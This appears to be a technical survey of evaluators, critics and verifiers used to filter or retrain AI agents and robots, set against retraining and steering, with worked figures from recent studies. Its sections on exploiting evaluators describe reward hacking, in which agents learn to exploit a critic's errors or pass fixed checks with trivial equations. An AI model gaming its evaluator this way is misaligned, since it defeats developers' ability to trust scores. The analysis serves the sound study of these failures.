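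Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied this last case using about 38,000 real conversations between users and coding agents. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declares the work finished. One possible label was whether the project accepted the resulting *pull request*, a proposed change to its code. Only 6% of segments had this label, and it is noisy because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and users may undo the agent's changes or add their own fixes before the project accepts the pull request.

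The other label, *code survival*, is the fraction of a segment's code that remains in the accepted version. If an agent writes 40 lines and 30 remain, the segment scores 0.75. This label assigns credit more precisely, but only 4% of segments had a score.

To use the unlabelled segments, the team defined 24 features that another language model could identify from the conversation, such as skipped tests, a misunderstood request or a frustrated user. They then trained a critic to predict both these features and success. On two coding benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower when there were failures such as insufficient testing or an incomplete implementation. These correlations were weaker in real use, where the outcome labels are noisier.

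### Training on logged runs

The simplest evaluator is a *trajectory critic*, which reads the log of a whole run, including every command and result, and estimates the probability that the run succeeded. Training it requires one label per run. If a coding agent has tried to fix 100 bugs and 40 of its fixes passed the tests, the test results supply all 100 labels.

A *step-level value model* instead estimates the probability that the agent will succeed if it takes a given action now. Training it requires a label for each step, and the run's outcome is a poor label for the same reason that HDH counted some good grips as failures. In a failed run of 30 steps, the coding agent may have found the right file at step 3 and ruined the fix at step 20.

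If the program can restore the software to its condition at an earlier step, it can measure that step's value directly. For example, it can have the frozen agent finish the task ten times from just after step 3. If six attempts succeed, the label is 0.6. If only one in ten succeeds from just after step 20, the label there is 0.1, so something went wrong in between. These labels are rough, since an estimate of 0.6 from ten attempts has a standard error of about 0.15. They also take a lot of computation, because labelling all 30 steps requires 300 more partial runs. The method doesn't suit a live website, where the program can't undo a purchase.

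Bootstrapping avoids the extra runs but lets errors spread between steps. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) lists two earlier coding critics that learn by bootstrapping.

At run time, the agent can propose several actions for the value model to score. If the scores are 0.62, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10, the program rejects the last action and runs the first. The rejected action could be a call to a missing tool or a valid command that doesn't advance the task. A value model trained on task success doesn't distinguish these cases, because it estimates the feasibility of the whole task rather than of the next step.

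A trajectory critic can only judge a run after the agent has acted. It suits tasks where the agent can make several attempts in separate copies of the software and the program can keep the best one. Wang and colleagues used their critic to choose among eight attempts. In cases where the choice could affect the outcome, the success rate was 15.9 points higher than with a random choice. A version that stopped early gained 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts.

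### SWE-Critix

Hu and Chong trained a trajectory critic, SWE-Critix, on a public collection of 258,000 recorded runs, of which 155,000 had passed their tests. A single agent using a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model produced all the runs. SWE-Critix is a separate 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a run, writes an analysis and answers yes or no. Training the critic doesn't affect the agent, because the training uses only recorded runs.

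Training had two stages. In the first, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared a successful and a failed run on the same bug and explained why the outcomes differed. Hu and Chong adapted these explanations to single runs and trained the critic to reproduce them, using about 10,000 runs. In the second stage, the critic judged the other training runs, about 90% of the total, and received a reward of +1 when its answer matched the test results and −1 when it didn't.

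On bugs that Hu and Chong had kept out of training, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. These gains look better than they are because the original model is a weak baseline. About 66% of the test runs had succeeded, so a critic that always answered yes would also have scored 66%. The original model came close to always answering yes, and correctly identified only 51 of 14,704 failures. Its accuracy fell below 66% partly because almost a tenth of its answers didn't follow the required format.

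The final critic is useful, though it makes many errors. Of every 1,000 test runs, about 662 succeeded. The critic accepts 685 runs, including 564 of the successes, and rejects 315, including 98 successes. As a result, 82% of accepted runs succeeded, compared with 66% of all runs, but the critic also accepts 36% of the failed runs. The results vary by source. On the smallest of the three groups of bugs, the critic's accuracy was 62%, while accepting every run would have given 68%.

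Hu and Chong have so far measured only how well the critic classifies finished runs. They haven't tested whether an agent solves more bugs when the critic filters its attempts. They also removed runs longer than 64,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and runs that ended without a fix, so the accuracy figures don't cover the longest runs, which would be the most work for a person to check.

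### Predicting failure before the end

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a much smaller evaluator, Precog-RM, that can judge an unfinished run. A frozen model turns each action and each result into a list of numbers, and a small network condenses these into a single point. For each task, the program averages the points of a few successful runs and a few failed runs to get two reference points. The probability that a new run will succeed is then

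p = exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₀)]

where d₁ is its distance from the success point and d₀ its distance from the failure point. A run at a distance of 1 from success and 2 from failure gets a probability of 0.73.

The program stops a run only when the evaluator is confident that the run will succeed or confident that it will fail. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the program stopped 45% of runs early on a customer-service benchmark, where the predictions were right 84% of the time, and 37% on a benchmark of calls to software tools, where they were right 90% of the time. The evaluator was therefore somewhat overconfident on the customer-service benchmark. On simulated medical diagnosis, the evaluator did little better than chance at any threshold, though the program also stopped fewer runs there.

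This evaluator needs labelled runs of the same task. These are easy to collect when an agent practises a task many times, but a user's new request has no earlier runs. Gill and colleagues also excluded tasks on which the agent always succeeded or always failed, so their results don't cover tasks the agent cannot do.

### Checking claims about the state

Song and Cai's system, Hybrid-WM, compares a language-model agent's predictions with those of a small network. The agent works on simulated workflows in which each item is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. It chooses an action and predicts how the statuses will change. The network, trained on transitions from the environment's true rules, makes its own prediction and also estimates whether the action is valid and how risky it is. The language model's weights stay the same.

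The program measures agreement by dividing the number of items that both the agent and the network predict will change by the number that at least one of them predicts will change. If the agent predicts changes to items A and B and the network predicts changes to B and C, the agreement is 1/3. If the agent predicts that the door will open and the network predicts no change, it is 0. The program allows the action if agreement is high, raises its estimated risk if agreement is moderate, and makes the agent revise its prediction or its action if agreement is low. The formula ignores what the items change to, so if the agent predicts that a step will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, their agreement is perfect. The separate risk estimate may still catch the mistake.

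In the main experiment, the success rate rose from 66.8% for an agent that replans after each step to 83.8% with the checks. The share of predicted statuses that were wrong fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. Rejecting invalid actions contributed little by itself. A version that used only the validity estimate cut invalid actions from 17.0% to 8.7%, but its success rate rose from 64.9% to just 66.0%. Most of the gain appeared only when the predicted state changes, the corrections and the risk estimates were used together.

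These figures come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, including how often its corrections succeed, so the gain depends on how accurately Song and Cai calibrated the program. When they ran the real GPT-4o-mini on the four kinds of task, the checks reduced wrong status predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. Success was already 100% without the checks, so it couldn't improve. In another live test, on one of the four kinds, the checks raised success from 75.5% to 79.5%. Song and Cai don't explain why these rates are lower than the 100% in the first live test. On a different task, finding a path through a large database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, although about 80% of the agent's state predictions were still wrong.

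There is fairly good evidence that the checks reduce false claims, but little evidence that they help real agents finish tasks. The network also learned from the environment's own rules, which an agent on the web doesn't have. Song and Cai mention two web agents that predict the results of their actions, WMA, which trains a language model to make the predictions, and WebDreamer, which prompts an existing one. According to Song and Cai, neither compares two independent predictions in this way.

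*LLMV-AgE* (Chi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks subgoals in Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated maps. A language model breaks the game into subgoals, and another agent learns to carry them out through reinforcement learning. A check on meaning would catch a subgoal such as "bake a cake", which the game doesn't allow, and a check on feasibility would catch "mine iron" when the player has no stone pickaxe. The system sends invalid plans back for revision. Chi and colleagues report significantly more efficient exploration and a more robust policy. However, the acting agent trains on the checked subgoals, so the improvement combines the effects of better plans and better training.

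### Admitting only reliable verifiers

*SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single evaluator with a set of small programs, each checking one constraint. A travel plan, for example, might have one program for the budget and another for the hotel's rating. A language model writes each program, tests it against graded plans from the original agent, and revises it after reading the program's mistakes. The benchmark's automatic grader supplies the labels, so nobody has to label plans by hand. The planner's weights and tools stay frozen, but the system also changes the planner's prompt and the code that repairs its plans.

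A verifier joins the set only if it has a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.55. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that it catches. Suppose 20 of 100 plans exceed the budget, and a verifier flags 15 plans, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.60, so it passes. SWE-Critix, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.64 on failed runs, would fail on precision. The higher threshold for precision makes sense for an add-on filter, because a false alarm can spoil a good plan, while a missed violation leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the filter.

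The limits are only as reliable as the sample used to set them. A verifier whose warnings are right 70% of the time still has a 12% chance of being right six times in a row. The final travel system was much stricter, acting on checks of the user's explicit requirements only at a precision of 0.98 or more, and on common-sense checks only at 0.999. It kept a repaired plan only if the repair removed a violation without causing another.

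Verifiers for the budget, the highest-rated hotel and the cheapest direct train made no errors on the graded plans. Those that depended on the distance between places failed because the plans contained no usable distances. One had a precision of 0.26, so about three in four of its warnings were false. The admission test rejected such verifiers, so the agent got no help with those constraints.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the planner, the travel score rose from 76.5 to 84.3 out of 100, and the shopping score from 83.4 to 94.6. The share of fully correct travel plans barely changed, from 28% to 30%, while the share of fully correct shopping carts rose from 50% to 79%. These scores include tasks that the system had used for training, but its results on the other tasks were about the same. An alternative method that rewrites the agent's code did as well on travel and slightly worse on shopping, but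 generated four to five times as many plans during its search.

Another weakness of the shopping result is that the repair code learned to add missing products but never to remove any, because the grader doesn't penalise unwanted items. A real customer would have to pay for them. The verifiers for unwanted items had failed the admission test, so no part of the system counteracted this.

### Trained critics and prompted judges

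Many systems use a general-purpose model instead of training an evaluator. In *ReGE* (2026), for instance, a model reads several attempts at a task and picks the one it judges most likely to be fully correct. A later agent can use that attempt as guidance. The model receives no success labels, and if it fails to give a usable answer, the program selects the first attempt.

Such a judge is quick to set up, but it may favour long or well-formatted attempts. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests for these preferences by asking evaluators to choose the better attempt in each pair, where some attempts fail only narrowly. It presents each pair in both orders, since a judge may also favour whichever attempt comes first.

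*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares trained and untrained critics on the same coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic points out mistakes and suggests a direction, but it doesn't reject anything, and the frozen agent chooses every command. The team trained small Qwen models to imitate the advice of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then trained some of them further to prefer correct and clear advice. On 500 real software bugs, the best trained critic for each of six agents raised that agent's success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

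Adding a 4-billion-parameter critic to GPT-OSS-120B helped only after the critic was trained. The agent's success rate was 20.4% alone, 16.8% with the critic before training, and 34.8% with the trained critic. A strong prompted model was a better critic than a small trained one. Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of the bugs alone, 13.8% with a trained 8-billion-parameter critic, and 26.8% with Opus 4.6 as the critic. For this agent and another Qwen model, the versions with Opus cost five to six times as much to run.

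A critic that gives advice can also end up doing the agent's work. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus, the critic, suggest specific code, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the bugs. In 23 of the 50 cases they examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final fix were copies of Opus's. A filter only chooses among the agent's own proposals, so gains from advice overstate what rejection alone could achieve.

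### Does an evaluator work on a newer agent?

Developers replace language models often, so an evaluator that works for only one model has a short life. Gill and colleagues trained Precog-RM on some agents' runs and tested it on others, always on tasks outside its training set. The table gives the AUROC:

| Training runs from | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
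|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| the two other agents | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

An evaluator trained on one agent loses some accuracy on another, but training on two agents recovers most of the loss. The remaining gap is 0.02 to 0.03 for each of the three agents, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which is by far the strongest of them on a related test. The DeepSeek-V3.2 result is the closest of these to a test on a newer, better agent. However, each test began with four successful and four failed runs of the task.

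Gandhi and colleagues similarly found that a critic trained only on the runs of CWM-32B, a coding model, raised the success rates of two Qwen agents by 3.6 and 2.6 points. Adding a Qwen agent's runs to the training data increased the gains to 5.2 and 5.0 points. The variety of agents in the training data may matter less when the critic learns to predict more than the final outcome. Wang and colleagues report that critics trained only to predict success can overfit to one language model, while those also trained to predict the 24 features worked across models.

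Changing the kind of task reduces performance more. Precog-RM did no better than an untrained version of the same network on a benchmark absent from its training data. The critics that Wang and colleagues trained only on coding benchmarks had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 in real use, slightly worse than guessing.

The SBCO verifiers transferred well between agents. Kulkarni and colleagues attached the verifiers and repair code developed for GPT-5.4-mini, unchanged, to a weaker Mistral model. Its travel score rose from 32.2 to 42.1, and a set developed for Mistral did no better, at 41.8. Its shopping score rose from 62.3 to 94.4, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's, probably because the repair code fills much of the cart itself.

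Whether a plan exceeds the budget doesn't depend on which agent wrote it, so these verifiers, like Dyna's one-step evaluator, still work well when the agent changes. But a critic trained on a weak agent's runs to predict whether an agent will finish a difficult repair may reject plans that a stronger agent could carry out.

The same error rates also do more harm when the agent is better, as they do with a better generator. If SWE-Critix kept its error rates while judging a new agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate among accepted runs would rise only to about 98%, and four in five rejections would be mistakes. A developer therefore needs a new sample of the agent's runs, labelled without the evaluator's help, before attaching an old evaluator to a new agent. The developer can use this sample to reset the threshold or decide that the filter is no longer worth using.

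## Filtering compared with retraining

Instead of adding a filter, a developer can retrain the agent. Retraining updates the weights of the policy or the generator so that the agent makes better proposals, whereas a filter only removes some of the proposals it receives.

### What a filter can change

Suppose an agent draws proposals from its policy until the evaluator accepts one. The agent then follows a new policy,

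π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · 1[accepted] / Z

where 1[accepted] is 1 for an accepted proposal and 0 for a rejected one, and Z is the probability that the evaluator accepts a random draw. For example, an agent might go left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3 and straight on with probability 0.2. If the evaluator rejects "left", Z is 0.5, and the filtered agent goes right 60% of the time and straight on 40% of the time. The ratio between the two accepted options stays at 3 to 2.

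The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies has a simple form. Every accepted proposal becomes 1/Z times as likely, so

Σ π′ log(π′ / π) = log(1/Z) = −log Z.

The divergence is 0.69 in the left-or-right example. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the evaluator accepted 882, so the divergence was only 0.13 and no proposal became more than 1.13 times as likely. A small divergence is useful if the developer has already tested the original agent, because the filtered agent will mostly behave the same way, but it also limits how much the filter can improve the agent.

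Many robot filters draw N proposals from the agent and keep the highest-scoring one. This can make a proposal at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be without the filter, because the agent can only choose it if one of the N draws produces it.

If each draw has a 0.05 probability of producing a good plan, 16 independent draws have a 56% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Reaching 90% takes 45 draws, or 230 if the probability per draw is 0.01 and 2,302 if it is 0.001. These figures assume that the evaluator always recognises a good plan. If the probability is zero, even a perfect evaluator can only reject every plan, however many are drawn.

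An agent that never completes a task may still make good proposals at each step. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent has an even chance of getting each one right. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts would probably show no successes. With a perfect evaluator, the success rate rises to 5.6% if the agent makes two proposals per step, and to 52% if it makes four. To find out whether a filter could help, a developer should sample several proposals at each step and check whether any are good, rather than rely on the agent's success rate.

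Retraining can enable an agent to propose actions it could not propose before. For example, a robot that has never opened a coffee machine can learn the movement from demonstrations. But retraining needs either demonstrations or a reward signal and many attempts, and most of the computation happens before the agent benefits. It can also damage other skills, because the same weights support many behaviours.

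### Changing what the generator learns from

Zhao and colleagues tried a limited form of retraining by changing the generator's training data. As described earlier, FUTURE led to the fewest temporarily infeasible targets.

The SwordShieldMonster episode from the section on training data shows why. The agent picks up the sword on move 6 and the shield on move 12, then reaches the monster on move 18. At move 15, the agent holds both items, so it can no longer reach the states from the first 11 moves. EPISODE would choose one of these as the generator's example about two times in three (11 of the other 17 states). FUTURE would never choose one, because it uses only states that the agent reached later. The few remaining errors with FUTURE probably arise because a neural network generalises imperfectly between similar scenes.

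This change takes almost no extra work, since the generator needs training data anyway. It also removes errors at their source, so the planner doesn't have to replace rejected proposals. But it doesn't guarantee that the remaining proposals are feasible, and FUTURE may make the generator less likely to propose places that the agent could reach but hasn't yet tried to. The evaluator's gains in the main experiments were in addition to this improvement.

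The experiments don't include a retraining baseline with an equal computation budget. Adding an evaluator requires computation to train another network and calculate scores, so a fair test would give the original agent the same total computation, through more generator updates or a larger network, for example. Without that test, the results show that the evaluator helps these agents, but not that it is a better use of computation than further training.

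### A direct comparison on robots

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with retraining in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*. They started with π₀, a generalist robot policy that often fails when a user words an instruction unusually. They used the same robot demonstrations, with 16 extra wordings of each instruction, either to retrain π₀ or to train a separate evaluator called CoVer.

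The demonstrations contain only successes, so CoVer learns by matching actions to their scenes and instructions. In each training batch of thousands of examples, it learns to score each action high with its own scene and instruction and low with the others. The score therefore measures how well an action fits an instruction, not the probability that the robot will finish the task.

Before the robot starts, another model writes eight rewordings of the user's instruction based on the scene. At each decision, π₀ proposes five short action sequences for each wording. CoVer scores all 40, and the program picks the wording with the highest average score and then the best sequence for that wording. This method ranks proposals and has no rejection threshold. It also does more than filter, because the rewordings can lead π₀ to propose actions that it would never propose for the original instruction.

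The team tested π₀ in simulation with deliberately awkward instructions. Four tasks resembled the training data, and three added unfamiliar objects and clutter. The last column adds up the training computation for each version, taking the original π₀ as 1:

| Version | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original π₀ | 41.5% | 29.7% | 1 |
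| Original with one random rewording | 42.3% | 28.7% | 1 |
| Retrained π₀ | 44.0% | 48.7% | 16 |
| Original with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% | 4.8 |
| Retrained π₀ with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% | 19.8 |

CoVer alone beat retraining alone by 13.0 points on the familiar tasks and 12.3 on the unfamiliar ones, with less than a third of the training computation. A random rewording barely changed the averages, so the gain depends on CoVer's choices. The larger gains over retraining reported in the abstract, 22 and 13 points, match the last row of the table, which combines CoVer with retraining. Adding retraining to CoVer gained only one more point on the unfamiliar tasks.

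On two tasks with a real robot, CoVer's success rates were 30 and 60 points higher than those of the retrained policy.

The title's claim is fair for this comparison, but the comparison is narrow. Kwok and colleagues tested only one form of retraining, which was further training on reworded instructions with the same demonstrated movements. They didn't try new demonstrations or let the robot learn from its own successes and failures. The instructions were also awkwardly worded, which suits a method that rewords them.

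Filtering and retraining used equal amounts of training data, but filtering needed more computation per decision. In timing tests with π₀.₅, a newer version of the policy, generating one proposal took 56 milliseconds, while generating and scoring 16 took 453. CoVer's scoring took 8 of those milliseconds, and generating the proposals took the rest. The main experiments used 40 proposals per decision, more than the largest batch in the timing tests.

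This extra time eventually cancels the time saved in training. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours on one processor and training a filter takes 20. If the filter adds 0.4 seconds to each decision, the added time reaches 80 hours, the amount saved, after 720,000 decisions. A robot that makes two decisions per second would make that many in 100 hours of operation. Filtering therefore suits an agent that the developer will soon replace or use only occasionally, while retraining becomes more attractive for an agent that many people use all day.

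The tests with π₀.₅ also show the limits of filtering. On three difficult simulated tasks, CoVer raised success from 10.7% to 33.3% at scrubbing a pan, from 0.7% to 5.3% at putting food in a bowl, and from 0% to 0.7% (one success in 150 episodes) at stacking blocks. The gain was largest on the task where π₀.₅ already succeeded most often. Either π₀.₅ rarely proposed the right movements for stacking blocks, or CoVer failed to recognise them.

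A poorly matched evaluator can make an agent much less successful. When Kwok and colleagues attached an older evaluator, RoboMonkey, to the policy π₀, success on familiar tasks fell from 41.5% to 7.5%. RoboMonkey was trained on a different policy's actions, and it judged single steps, whereas π₀ plans several steps together. A developer can restore the original agent by removing the evaluator.

### Learning from a fleet of robots

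A stronger form of retraining uses the robot's own experience. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one generalist policy on 16 two-armed robots at once. The robots restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. The policy first learned from stored data, including demonstrations, earlier successes and failures, and recordings of people exploring ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. People stepped in when a robot needed correcting, and a central computer kept updating the shared policy.

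A policy that had only imitated demonstrations averaged 0.76 over eight tasks. The average rose to 0.88 after learning from the stored data and to 0.95 after the practice. On the four long tasks, which took three to five minutes each, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.91, with human graders giving partial credit for each stage. Two other retraining methods averaged 0.85. The robots also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average, and the retrained policy needed no extra proposals.

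Wang and colleagues didn't include a filter in the comparison, so the results don't show how much of the gain a filter could have achieved. Testing a filter built from the same robot-hours would have been informative, and the method already trains a critic that could have scored proposals. The scores also cover only the eight training tasks, so they don't show whether other skills got worse.

The training is closer to filtering than it first appears. It moves the policy towards

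π\*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π₀ here stands for the policy before reinforcement learning, Q is the critic's estimate of an action's value, and λ controls how strongly the critic affects the result. This is another way of reweighting existing proposals, and V-GPS weights its sampled actions by a similar exponential. In theory, an action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under both methods.

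In practice, filtering and retraining differ greatly when the good action is rare. Suppose a good action has a probability of 0.001, and the critic gives it 1,000 times the weight of the alternatives. A policy retrained to match those weights would choose the good action about 50% of the time. A filter would need about 693 draws from the original policy to have an even chance of seeing it once. Retraining does this search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters, provided that the critic is right and the training reaches its target.

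### Steering a frozen policy

A third option is to change the policy's proposals as it generates them, without changing its weights. *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that start with random noise and turn it into actions over several steps. At each step, the policy predicts a *velocity*, the direction and size of the next change to the noisy actions.

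The method trains two small networks, each about 1% of the size of the main policy. The *reference proxy* learns to imitate the frozen policy on scenes from the new task. The *task proxy* starts as a copy of the reference and then learns from 50 demonstrations. The program adds part of the difference between them to the main policy's velocity:

v = v_base + γ (v_task − v_ref)

Suppose the main policy's velocity in one direction is −1.0, the reference proxy's is −0.9 and the task proxy's is 0.6. With γ = 0.4, the program adds 0.6, so the velocity becomes −0.4. If the two proxies agree, the program leaves the robot's behavior unchanged.

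The reference proxy is needed because a small network makes its own errors. The two proxies have many of these errors in common, so subtracting one from the other removes the shared ones. When Ning and colleagues subtracted the main policy's velocity instead of the reference proxy's, average success in simulation fell from 64% to 55%.

Steering differs from filtering because it produces actions that the original policy might almost never produce. Ning and colleagues point out that methods that only reweight a policy's existing behaviour can't reach actions to which the policy gives negligible probability. Across eight real and four simulated tasks, steering raised the average success rate by 55 points, and the robot succeeded at four real tasks that π₀.₅ had never completed.

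One study compared steering with *LoRA*, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices and adds them to the policy's weights. Both methods used the same demonstrations and number of trainable parameters. Steering had a higher average success rate and took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 16.3 hours for LoRA. Steering added only 6 milliseconds per decision because the proxies can run alongside the main policy.

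The team also disturbed the robot mid-task, for example by unfolding jeans it had partly folded. Success fell by 7.8 points with steering and 15.8 with LoRA. The demonstrations contained no recoveries of this kind, so the robot had to rely on what the original policy had learned. The result supports the concern that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can weaken other skills.

The advantage shrinks when training has more resources. LoRA matched the 64% success rate in simulation with eight times as many trainable parameters. On the two hardest simulated tasks, a small policy trained from scratch nearly caught up with steering when it had 200 demonstrations instead of 50. The comparison therefore favours steering when demonstrations are scarce. It included only ten trials per method on each real task, and it didn't measure how a filter would have done.

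### Using the evaluator as a reward

The program can also use the evaluator to retrain the agent instead of rejecting each bad proposal. The evaluator's score serves as a reward, so that the agent learns to make fewer bad proposals.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, tested an evaluator in both roles. Their agents propose changes to machine-learning programs, and the true check is slow because it requires training and testing each changed program. The evaluator, a language model called an *idea-level critic*, reads a description of the change and predicts whether it will improve the program, make no difference or make it worse. They trained critics with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters on the results of earlier changes. On separate test examples, these critics were right 61% and 63% of the time, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model.

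As a filter, the critic chose one of 16 ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro before each true check. Every version had 30 true checks per task. The average score over 11 fields was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 when Gemini itself chose, and about 41.5 with either trained critic. Bai and colleagues attribute these moderate gains to the fixed source of ideas, since the critic can only choose from what Gemini proposes.

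The critic helped train a smaller language model to propose better ideas by supplying most of the rewards. The training method compares several ideas for the same program and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Bai and colleagues allowed 10,000 true checks in total. Checking every idea used them up after about 40 training steps. With the critic, only 36.3% of ideas needed a true check, so training continued for about 110 steps. This raised the final score from 19.6 to 25.2 for the 9-billion-parameter agent and from 19.3 to 24.6 for the 35-billion-parameter one.

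These gains can't be compared directly with the filter's, because the agents and procedures were different. They also don't mean that the critic's rewards are better than true checks, because the version with the critic trained more and used extra computation to run the critic 16 times for each idea. The result shows that many rewards of mixed quality can be more useful than fewer accurate ones when true checks require a lot of resources.

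### Learning to exploit the evaluator

An agent trained on an evaluator's scores may learn to exploit the evaluator's errors. Training makes high-scoring proposals more common, even when those scores are wrong. This can do more damage than a planner's search for high scores, because training repeats the selection and stores the result in the agent's weights.

Suppose an agent chooses a sound plan 99.9% of the time and a faulty one 0.1% of the time. The evaluator scores the sound plan 0.8 and mistakenly scores the faulty one 0.9. A filter that picks the highest-scoring of 16 draws will choose the faulty plan about 1.6% of the time, and this rate won't change unless the agent changes. Now suppose each round of training multiplies a plan's probability by exp(score/0.1) and rescales the total to 1. The odds of the faulty plan then grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. Its probability reaches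 52% after seven rounds and over 99% after twelve.

Tying the agent to a fixed earlier policy limits this growth. With the formula from the fleet study, the factor of 2.7 would apply only once, however long training continued. The agent would choose the faulty plan about 0.3% of the time, but it would also learn less from correct scores.

Another option is to run the true check when the evaluator gives inconsistent answers. Bai and colleagues run the evaluator 16 times on each idea. If at most three answers disagree with the majority, the program uses the majority answer as the reward; otherwise, it runs the true check. On their test examples, a rule of this kind caught about 70% of the evaluator's errors while sending about 30% of ideas to the true check.

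Errors that the rule misses still become rewards. If the critic were wrong about 300 of 1,000 ideas, the rule would catch 210 of those errors. The remaining 90 would be among the roughly 700 ideas that skipped the true check, so about 13% of the critic's rewards would be wrong. The critic gives the same wrong answer almost every time in these cases, which makes them especially easy for an agent to learn to exploit. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would help find them. A 5% sample would raise the share of ideas that need a true check from 36.3% to about 39.5%.

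Exploitation isn't inevitable over a short period of training. Bai and colleagues also trained an agent on the critic's rewards alone, with no true checks, and its performance generally improved over 160 steps on the two tasks they examined. That is mildly reassuring, but two tasks and 160 steps are too few to show how often exploitation would occur elsewhere or after longer training.

### Lowering rewards for suspicious scenes

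A robot that practises only in a world model's imagined video may also exploit the model's errors by finding actions that succeed because the video is wrong. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluator to reduce the reward for such successes. The evaluator takes the imagined frames and the actions, and estimates how unreliable the frames are. It learns from recorded actions by comparing the world model's video with the real camera footage.

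The adjusted reward is

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

where R is the original reward, H is the unreliability score from 0 to 1, and α controls the size of the penalty.

The effect depends on the other attempts, because training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four imagined attempts consist of two failures, one convincing success with H = 0 and one suspicious success with H = 0.9. With α = 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.1. The average is 0.275, so training makes the suspicious success less likely. With α = 0.3, its reward is 0.73 and the average is 0.43, so training still makes it more likely.

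In Dyna, Zhao and colleagues used their evaluator to cancel suspect updates. HaWMPO instead applies a penalty, which, if strong, can train the robot to avoid an action merely because the video was poor. Its formula also can't correct a false failure, since a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever H is.

On a simulated benchmark, the average success rate was 48.7% before this training, 60.9% with the best competing method and 63.7% with HaWMPO. Chen and colleagues used results from the same benchmark to choose α for each group of tasks (0.3 for two groups and 1 for the third), so the gain may be slightly overstated. They also report two different success rates for the third group, 61.6% and 66.2%, without explaining the difference. On two tasks with a real robot, HaWMPO raised the number of successes from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the competing method.

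The experiments support lowering the reward for unreliable scenes, but they don't test whether a robot could learn to exploit the new evaluator. The formula gives the full reward to an imagined success that looks convincing, even if it is impossible.

### Rewards from fixed checks

Some evaluators are harder to exploit because they apply fixed rules. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) reward a language-model agent for intermediate steps that pass such rules. One rule tests whether a quotation appears in its source, and another tests whether an equation is correct. Developers can change the rules for a new kind of task without changing the training method.

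The total reward for a run is

R = wE + (1 − w)P

where E is the score for the final answer, P is the combined score from the checks, and w sets the balance between them. The checks are most useful when every attempt at a question is right or every attempt is wrong. The final answers then give the training method nothing to compare, but P can still separate careful attempts from careless ones.

On a benchmark of questions that require several facts, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 60.2% correctly after this training, compared with 57.7% after training only on final answers. The gain is modest and comes from written rules rather than a learned evaluator.

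An agent can still exploit fixed rules. Xu and colleagues note that a passed check establishes only what its rule tests, so an agent could learn to write easy equations that contribute nothing to the answer. The total for the checks can't exceed 1, which limits the reward from adding equations. But a wrong answer that passes every check can still get a higher reward than a right answer that passes half of them. If w is the weight on the final answer, the wrong answer gets 1 − w and the right one gets w + 0.5(1 − w), so the wrong answer gets more whenever w is below one third. Xu and colleagues train only on final answers for the first 50 updates and then choose w at random between 0 and 1 for each question. The right answer therefore gets more on average, 0.75 compared with 0.5, but the wrong one would get more in about a third of the later comparisons.

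The table compares filtering and steering with ordinary retraining and with retraining on an evaluator's scores:

| | Filtering | Steering | Ordinary retraining | Retraining on an evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Experience or labelled runs to train the evaluator | A few dozen demonstrations of the task | Demonstrations, or many attempts with known results | The evaluator's training data, new attempts by the agent and preferably some true checks |
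| Cost | Training the evaluator, then extra computation at every decision | Training two small networks, then a little computation at every decision | Mostly before use | Training both the evaluator and the agent, but nothing extra at each decision |
| Reversibility | The developer can switch it off | The developer can switch it off | The developer must restore the old weights and loses the improvements too | The same as ordinary retraining |
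| Ceiling | The best proposals the agent already makes | How much the small networks can learn, and how capable the original policy is | What the data and the network allow | What the evaluator can judge correctly |
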